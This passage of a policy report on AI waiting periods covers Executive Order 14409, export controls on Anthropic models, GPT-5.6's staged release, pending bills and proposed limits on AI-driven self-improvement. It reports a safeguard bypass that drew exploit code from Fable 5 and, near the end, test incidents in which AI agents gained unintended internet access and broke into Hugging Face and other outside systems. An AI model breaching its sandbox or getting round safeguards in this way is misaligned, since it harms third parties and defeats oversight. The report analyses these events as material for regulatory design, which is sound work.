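The best-documented reason these laws impose no waiting period is that legislators wrote them "to create more transparency", the intent stated in both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. A company can achieve that by publishing on the day of release, so no wait is needed.

California adopted this aim after an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, failed. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which emphasized transparency. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* calls SB 53 a strategic shift after criticism of the first bill's heavy mandates.

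Newsom's published objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This is unlikely to fully explain his veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. He probably treated the bills differently because SB 53 demanded less, though this is an inference from what he signed.

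Industry opposition is also documented, but to provisions other than a waiting period. CSIS reports that compulsory outside evaluation met fierce opposition in New York and was dropped from the final text. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. It seems reasonable to infer that companies would have fought a compulsory delay at least as hard, since an outside evaluation need not hold up a release. The inference is limited, because Illinois passed compulsory audits in a bill that OpenAI endorsed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

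CSIS found that EU member governments were reluctant from the outset to put any duties on frontier developers, and that legislators never considered a compulsory shutdown power. The Commission also said that in the first year the AI Office would work closely with companies following the Code so that they could place models on the market "without delay".

Limited legal authority best explains why the federal order imposed no wait. Biden's order relied on a power in the Defense Production Act to gather information from industry, which does not obviously include a power to make companies wait while the government reviews that information. A similar limit may apply in New York, where the new AI office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps use that power to require notice before training, but a 30-day ban on starting would be much harder to defend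 as a reporting requirement. State legislatures and the EU did not face this limit, since they were writing the statutes themselves.

The regulators' limited staff is probably another reason these laws impose no wait, although neither Newsom's published objection nor the findings in SB 53 mention it. California and Illinois send their reports to emergency-management agencies, and New York is creating an office inside its financial regulator. None of these bodies had a staff of AI evaluators when the laws passed, so they could not have met the deadline a waiting period would set. But the choice to require only reports may instead explain the lack of staff, because a legislature that wants only reports has little reason to hire people who can judge a model. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their Acts once these take effect in January 2027, and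 either state could fund reviewers the same way.

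## The US voluntary review of up to 30 days in 2026

The closest thing the United States has to a federal waiting period for AI models is a voluntary review. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with outside partners. By the end of that month, the government had used a different law to get two Anthropic models taken off the market, and OpenAI had postponed a public launch at officials' request. Critics now say the arrangement amounts to licensing, which the administration denies.

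### What section 3 provides

The order grew out of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of a model called Mythos. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), therefore deals with hacking ability. It does not mention biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

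Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret way of measuring how well a model can hack, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry, under which developers could:

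- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court.

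Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often said. It adds that the order never defines "trusted partners" or limits how long they may have exclusive access to the model. The 30 days are a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could take part by offering three days.

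The order makes both notice and waiting optional and creates no power to object, so it is not a notify-and-wait rule. It also has no default outcome. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called it "anybody's guess" what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the government had finished testing, or while the two sides still disagreed about a fix.

The developer in the running example could complete its whole 100-day run and use the model in-house without the order applying. It would have to ask whether the model was covered, because the test is a classified score, not an amount of compute such as the run's 1.7 × 10^27 operations.

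### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed that draft in full. Its section 3 is almost the same, including the disclaimer, but gives the government up to 90 days. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Trump adviser David Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

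WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies had also warned that 90 days was too long for such a fast-moving industry. Some preferred about 14 days, according to a CNN story that The Portland Medium reprinted. After the White House settled on 30 days, Sacks dropped his opposition. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him calling the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases".

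That makes sense if a developer already spends about a month testing a finished model. If the example developer plans 30 days of its own tests after the training run, a 30-day government review could run alongside them without delaying the release, while a 90-day review would delay it by 60 days. CSIS thinks the cut was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and those worried about innovation. The number seems to have come from bargaining over delay, not from an estimate of how long the testing would take.

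### The export controls of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. US officials helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to block access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models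 for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor because several older and weaker models could do the same things, though Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

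Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had promised to give the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments.

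None of this took place under the executive order. As the Brennan Center noted, the order gives Commerce only a consulting role, and the classified benchmark did not exist yet. HSF Kramer describes the controls as the first the United States had used to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government over the controls.

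### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had agreed to the voluntary review by June 5, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. It had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since about late May. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked it to restrict the launch to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

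On June 26 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts of the government's part in choosing them differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved the companies, and OpenAI had not expected officials to vet each customer. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

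More testing followed at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

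OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began and about six weeks after officials first saw it. The government had access for about a month before trusted partners did, and everyone else followed, which roughly matches the stages in the order. But the order sets no length for the partner stage, so OpenAI could promise customers only a release "in the coming weeks".

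The testing had some effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The Brennan Center had doubted that the government could do the work, partly because CISA had lost a third of its staff. Altman called officials' technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*), though he had good reason to stay on good terms with them.

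### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The agencies' deadline was August 1. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it but most developers of open-source models had not seen it.

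It was still unpublished on October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of organizations with early access to the models under review at roughly 100 in August and found no published criteria for choosing those organizations.

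On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These steps rely on auditors and directors to find problems, and none makes a developer wait. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn them into law over time.

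### Licensing or cooperation?

Conner had already made the critics' case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, which made OpenAI's cooperation voluntary "in name only". HSF Kramer, which advises businesses and has less of a political stake, also sees the threat of sudden export controls as a serious risk for any company that stays out of the review.

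The release of Fable 5 fits this view poorly. Anthropic released the model on June 9 without the permission a licensing law would have required, and the government intervened three days later because of new information. Commerce then imposed a literal licence requirement, but it came from export law and applied to two named models.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the critics, since officials vetted the customers and the public launch came two days after the reported go-ahead. But fear of export controls cannot explain why OpenAI joined the review, because it had agreed to do so a week before Commerce acted against Anthropic. CSIS adds that most large developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Two weeks after Anthropic's best models became unavailable, OpenAI accepted tighter limits than it had expected. The controls may well explain why, though nobody knows what would have happened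 if it had refused.

The administration is right about the law, since the order disclaims any licensing requirement and, as Just Security observes, cites no statute that could support one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its limited preview as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But the White House official's statement that companies alone decide timing and scope does not fit the events of June, when Anthropic could not restore foreign access to its models until the Commerce Department agreed.

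Companies seem to have chosen to enter the review but to have had much less choice about how it ended. Two episodes in one month are weak evidence for calling this a licensing system. The August framework may have replaced the bargaining with fixed steps or made it permanent, and outsiders cannot tell which while the text is secret.

### What a period fixed by statute would change

The merger rules described earlier also use a 30-day period, but Congress filled in the parts that the executive order leaves blank.

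| | Review under the order | Merger waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Models above a classified score | Deals above a published size |
| Start of the period | Open | Receipt of the required filings |
| Length | Up to 30 days, then an open-ended partner stage | Usually 30 days, longer if an agency demands more documents |
| Ground for stopping it | None | Likely harm to competition |
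| Silence means | Open | The companies may merge |
| Route to a court | No rights enforceable under the order | The agency must persuade a judge |

These gaps caused practical problems in June. Anthropic received an order with no stated criteria and had to work out what would satisfy the government. The lack of criteria also hurt the government. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and a federal judge had found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. People asked whether the export controls were part of the same conflict. The administration's allies denied it, but officials had no published standard to show that they would have treated another company the same way.

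The government can publish the rule while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy points out that export-control law has long published its thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period after which release is the default, a short list of possible outcomes, written reasons, and an appeal to a different authority. Under those terms, OpenAI could have told customers the latest possible launch date, barring the government's use of a specific legal power to stop the release.

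The informal process had one advantage in its speed. OpenAI's extra wait lasted 13 days and Anthropic's shutdown 19, both shorter than a standard merger review. Officials also acted within three days of Fable's release on a weakness that weeks of testing before launch had not resolved. Even with a fixed waiting period before release, the regulator would still need the power to act afterwards. The FDA's power to halt a drug trial immediately is a useful model because the law lists the grounds for a halt and the sponsor knows how to respond.

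Neither Anthropic nor Conner objects to the government having such a power. Anthropic wants the ability to block unsafe releases to rest on a transparent statutory process, and Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the broader question of whether Congress should require testing before release, since a voluntary review misses any developer that declines to take part. Several bills now before Congress address these questions.

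A statute would also have to address the export-control power. If Commerce can still cut off a model the day after it clears a 30-day review, based on facts the government already had, the developer gains little certainty from waiting. One solution would be to let officials use other powers against a cleared model only if new information emerges, such as the Amazon report, or if the developer withheld something during the review.

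## Bills and proposals that would add a waiting period or a power to block

Most proposals for a federal AI law contain only part of a notify-and-wait rule. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make a developer give the government a new model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, but would give no official the power to object. H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model at any time, but sets no waiting period. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

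| Proposal | Advance notice? | Wait? | Ground of objection | Silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, S. 5061 | Yes, by giving access to the model | 21 days before release | None | The developer may release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Yes, through compulsory testing | No fixed period | Failure to take part or supply information | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Not of each run or model | No | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer carries on |
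| Amodei's outline | Risk assessment when training or internal use starts | 60 to 90 days before the model helps build the next | Dangerous capability without matching safety | The wait ends by itself |
| Anthropic's own rule | No | 14 days, for the same use only | None | The wait ends by itself |

### Access for 21 days

Under Warner's bill, the developer must give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights and the software needed to run them. The agency can test the model during the 21 days, but the developer may then release it whatever the tests show, so this is not a notify-and-wait rule.

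The 21 days would instead give operators of critical infrastructure, and the firms that supply their software, time to see how a new model affects their systems before the public gets it. They would do this in a secure test-bed run by the NSA, which would also send the developer voluntary security guidance. The wait makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because a defender who learns of a flaw three weeks early may be able to repair it. It would do much less about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a software patch can't fix that threat.

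The penalty clause makes it unclear whether a developer may release a model if the NSA sends no guidance. A developer who breaks the 21-day rule must pay at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance", but the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to send that guidance. On the most natural reading, the clause affects only developers who failed to give access on time. But a cautious lawyer might advise even a client who gave access on time to hold the release until the guidance arrives, however long that takes.

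Another clause makes the duty fairly easy to evade. Before suing, the Attorney General must warn the developer, which then has seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access to it. A developer could skip the wait, sell the model until the warning came, and then comply, probably without paying anything. If the developer had published the weights, withdrawing the model would achieve very little.

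The bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities and leaves a new board to work out which capabilities count. So the developer in the running example could not tell from its 1.7 × 10^27 operations whether it had to give access. It could also use the finished model in-house indefinitely without giving access, because the duty applies only to models that enter commerce.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would more than double the access period, to 45 days before release. A Republican objection blocked it on the Senate floor on September 29, 2026. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner would not give up. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, so a single objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

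Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with up to 30 days to review a model, the same maximum as in Executive Order 14409. A standards body might hire specialists faster than a government agency can, which would help with the staffing problem described earlier, but it might be lenient with the industry if the industry funded it. A statute based on the idea would also need a minimum review period, which the order lacks. The review could not change anything unless the body, or an official it reported to, could hold a model back.

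### A ban until the developer cooperates

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over the materials the department requested, including the weights. Anyone who released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

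This gives the department some power over timing, because a developer may not release its model while a request is unanswered. But the bill sets no limit on how long testing can take and gives no ground for refusing a model that does badly. The example developer could therefore face an open-ended delay, as it could under a licensing system, but without the licensing decision that would normally end the delay. The best argument for the design is that Congress would see real test results before writing permanent rules, which the bill also tells the department to propose.

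### An emergency order with no waiting period

The routine duties in the FRONTIER Act resemble those in the state laws, except that the Commerce Department would take the state's role. Nobody would have to give notice of a particular training run.

Section 8 goes much further than any state law. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has four steps:

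1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a full written finding.
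4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding.

A developer could not challenge an order in court while it was provisional, except by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order, but the judge would have to defer to the Secretary unless the order was arbitrary or unlawful. If Commerce stopped the example run, the chips might sit idle for 45 days, at a cost of $432 million, before a judge looked at the evidence. A developer that ignored the order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, slightly more than it spends on chips each day, and anyone who willfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

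The bill's definitions make "imminent catastrophic risk" a lower bar than the phrase suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. It defines an imminent one as "present or impending." Read literally, the risk has to be present, but the harm may be years away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so a drafter who wants the power to cover distant harms should say so explicitly.

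The bill leaves a similar gap at the start of training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that somebody makes available or uses in commerce. The example run would not pass that threshold until its sixth day, and its developer might argue that a half-trained model nobody uses is not in commerce. The developer could well lose that argument, because Section 8 expressly covers development, but one more sentence in the definition would prevent the dispute.

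Without advance notice, the Secretary has to learn of the danger in other ways, such as incident reports and outside assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or a model that escapes control, within 72 hours. The largest developers must also hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously, with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. If that organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary within 72 hours. An assessor who already knows the company may well spot trouble sooner than an official reading a notice. But the duty to hire an assessor covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The example developer would need about ten such runs in that time to meet the spending test, counting only its spending on chips.

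The bill also responds to the events of June 2026. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop Commerce from using export controls to avoid the hearing and the written finding. But section 8 might not have prevented the controls on Anthropic's models. The reported weakness let users find some software flaws, which is far less serious than 50 deaths, and Commerce could have cited a lesser ground that section 8 does not cover.

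Much of the opposition concerns state law. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It specifically mentions requirements to get approval before training or release. California therefore probably could not add its own notify-and-wait rule, at least not one that required a regulator's approval. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced, sets no end date for overriding state laws. A safety group had already complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

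The case for letting federal law override state laws is that companies could follow one national rule instead of several. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and would accept an override only for the specific matters a federal law already covers. A state that expects Congress to update its rules slowly has good reason to want the override limited in this way.

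### Persuading a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite a provision that would have overridden some state laws.

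Requiring an official to prove imminent catastrophe to a judge resembles merger review, where the agencies also have to persuade a judge. It protects developers from an official who acts on a grudge or a rumor, which was a concern after Anthropic's treatment in June. But the merger agencies get a waiting period and can demand documents before they sue. Without those powers, the official would probably lose, or would bring the case only after the harm had begun.

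Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a 72-hour emergency order. If an official wrongly stopped the example run for three days, the idle chips would cost about $29 million, far less than the $432 million for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. But Commerce kept its controls on Fable 5 for 18 days, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13, which suggests that a 72-hour order would often expire before officials finished investigating. They would then need a separate power to order a longer stop.

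### Amodei's outline and Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei called in June for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything then being seriously considered in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its lead. The proposal in the November essay goes further, but would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

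The outline has the parts of a notify-and-wait rule but keeps the wait separate from the power to block. As Parekh summarizes it, developers would also have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government or licensed outsiders would test models. A legislator could connect these parts by requiring developers to file the assessment and wait, then allowing them to proceed unless the tester objects.

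Amodei also proposes a different ground for objecting than Anthropic's October draft does. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes the call for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. An official could establish this by comparing test results with a published standard, without having to show that a catastrophe was close, although the standard itself would be difficult to write.

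The 60-to-90-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without people but may soon be able to. If each new model were immediately used to build the next, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

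Anthropic has begun with a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic describes the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the period.

The example developer's model, which finishes training on day 100, could start helping with the next one on day 114 under Anthropic's rule, or between days 160 and 190 under the proposed law. Researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime, so the developer's chips would not have to stand idle. The speed limit would therefore burden the developer much less than a wait before training. But this continued work also weakens the limit's effect, which is why Gould and Bostock expect even a 60-day wait to gain only a few months.

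A law based on this rule would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which overlap because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. It would also have to fix the day on which training ends, since developers often keep training a model after its main run. Someone would also have to decide which models advance the frontier. Anthropic's promise covers only its own research. If it released a model within the 14 days, outside researchers could use it to improve other AI systems before Anthropic's own staff did, unless the terms of service prevented them. This has not yet happened because Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models for now.

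The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), saw the gap between the 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure that investors and rivals put on AI companies. Amodei answers that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks companies need to stop altogether and considers 14 days almost too short to be worth discussing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had questioned in September whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

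Karpf's objection is an argument for a statute. Anthropic can drop an experiment when a rival catches up, and a company that waits alone bears the whole commercial cost. A legal wait would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. This explains why a company might recommend 60 days for everyone and adopt only 14 for itself, though it does not settle how long the wait should be.

### Prospects after the November elections

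In September 2026, Senate Republican leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz were discussing a possible compromise with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the planned bill the most likely route to action that year but reported that the two sides disagreed over how far it should go.

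Among other senators, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing the leadership for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Kennedy was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these.

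Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29, and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election. The Republican objection to the 45-day bill also came on September 29, and Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord that day.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The issue also does not divide neatly by party, since Hawley and Kennedy are Republicans. In the September talks, Republicans seem to have been offered an override of state laws in return for a federal power to block models. Democrats may now feel less need to accept that trade, while Republicans can still refuse a bill without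 the override. Amodei's November proposals have not obviously helped. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for them outside Anthropic.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress and can fix the drafting then. Warner's 21 days of access and the FRONTIER Act's emergency order could be combined fairly easily. A developer would give the government access to the model, wait three weeks, and release it unless Commerce had issued an order. To match the older regimes in which a regulator's silence still works as permission to proceed, the combined bill would also need to let officials object when a developer has supplied too little information.

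## Choosing the event that requires notice

A notify-and-wait rule has to specify what a company can't do until it has given notice and waited. For new chemicals it is manufacture, and for medical devices it is sale. For a frontier model it could be training, in-house use, sharing, release or later changes. If the rule applies at an early stage, the regulator can prevent more harm but knows less about the model. The best compromise seems to be to require a short notice before a large training run and a fuller one before the developer first uses the model in-house.

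| Event | What the regulator can still prevent | What the developer knows by then | What a wait holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Everything, including theft of the weights | Planned size and security, and how earlier models behaved | The chips, unless the developer files while installing them |
| Checkpoint during training | Further gains in capability, and any use | Test results for a half-trained model | The chips, in the middle of a run |
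| First internal deployment | In-house use, including AI research | Test results for a nearly finished model | Work with the new model |
| Sharing with partners | Wider access | Fuller tests and some in-house experience | Outside testing and early defensive work |
| Public release | Mass misuse and publication of the weights | Most of what it will learn before the public has the model | Sales |
| Major modification | Whatever the change adds | A lot about the old version, less about the new one | Improvements, and perhaps security fixes |

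A wait at a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) is the hardest to justify. Fourteen idle days in the middle of the example run would cost $134 million. A cheaper rule would require tests at set points in the run and an immediate report if a result passes a published threshold, and would let the regulator halt the run when that happens.

Internal deployment often begins before training ends. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Anthropic's statement that it put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional in-house use during late-stage training. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. If the example developer's engineers want to use a snapshot from day 80, a rule based on internal deployment has to apply by day 80, not after day 100.

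Requiring developers to wait before sharing a model would also keep it from outside testers whose findings the regulator needs. The law should exempt sharing for testing, as long as the testers contain the model properly.

A notice requirement is easiest to enforce if it applies at release, since everyone can see a release. But several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can cause harm well before then.

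### The test-environment incidents of 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. During these training experiments in late May, AI agents (copies of a model working through software tools) gained unintended internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance. That month, during tests of hacking ability, agents gained unintended internet access again and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

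Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, three months before the company found them. A test environment had an open internet connection, though Anthropic and its contractor believed it was sealed. One of the three models involved was an internal research model.

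Testing by outside organizations carries a similar risk. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The companies had told the models to attack computer systems and had switched off many of the usual safeguards, so the incidents don't show that ordinary training is this risky. But a release trigger would have missed the model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI never planned to release it. A notice before training would have covered that model if the run was large enough, but might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI thought its test environment was adequately isolated and would presumably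 have said so in the notice, so someone would have had to check that claim to find the problem.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover such tests?

The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

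Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly, partly by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On that reading, a small model built to study deception could be exempt, while a model built to advance a company's products would not be. The developer of the second model could still rely on Article 2(8) until it put the model into service. Pistillo acknowledges that how far the Act covers internal deployment is still an open question.

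The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. By December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January over the companies' alleged failure to assess risks during internal research.

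A new law can avoid this dispute by making its research exemption depend on containment. Testing would be exempt while the model has no route to outside systems and someone who can stop it is monitoring it. If containment fails, the exemption would end regardless of the developer's intent, and the developer would have to stop the test and report.

### Compute, spending or capability

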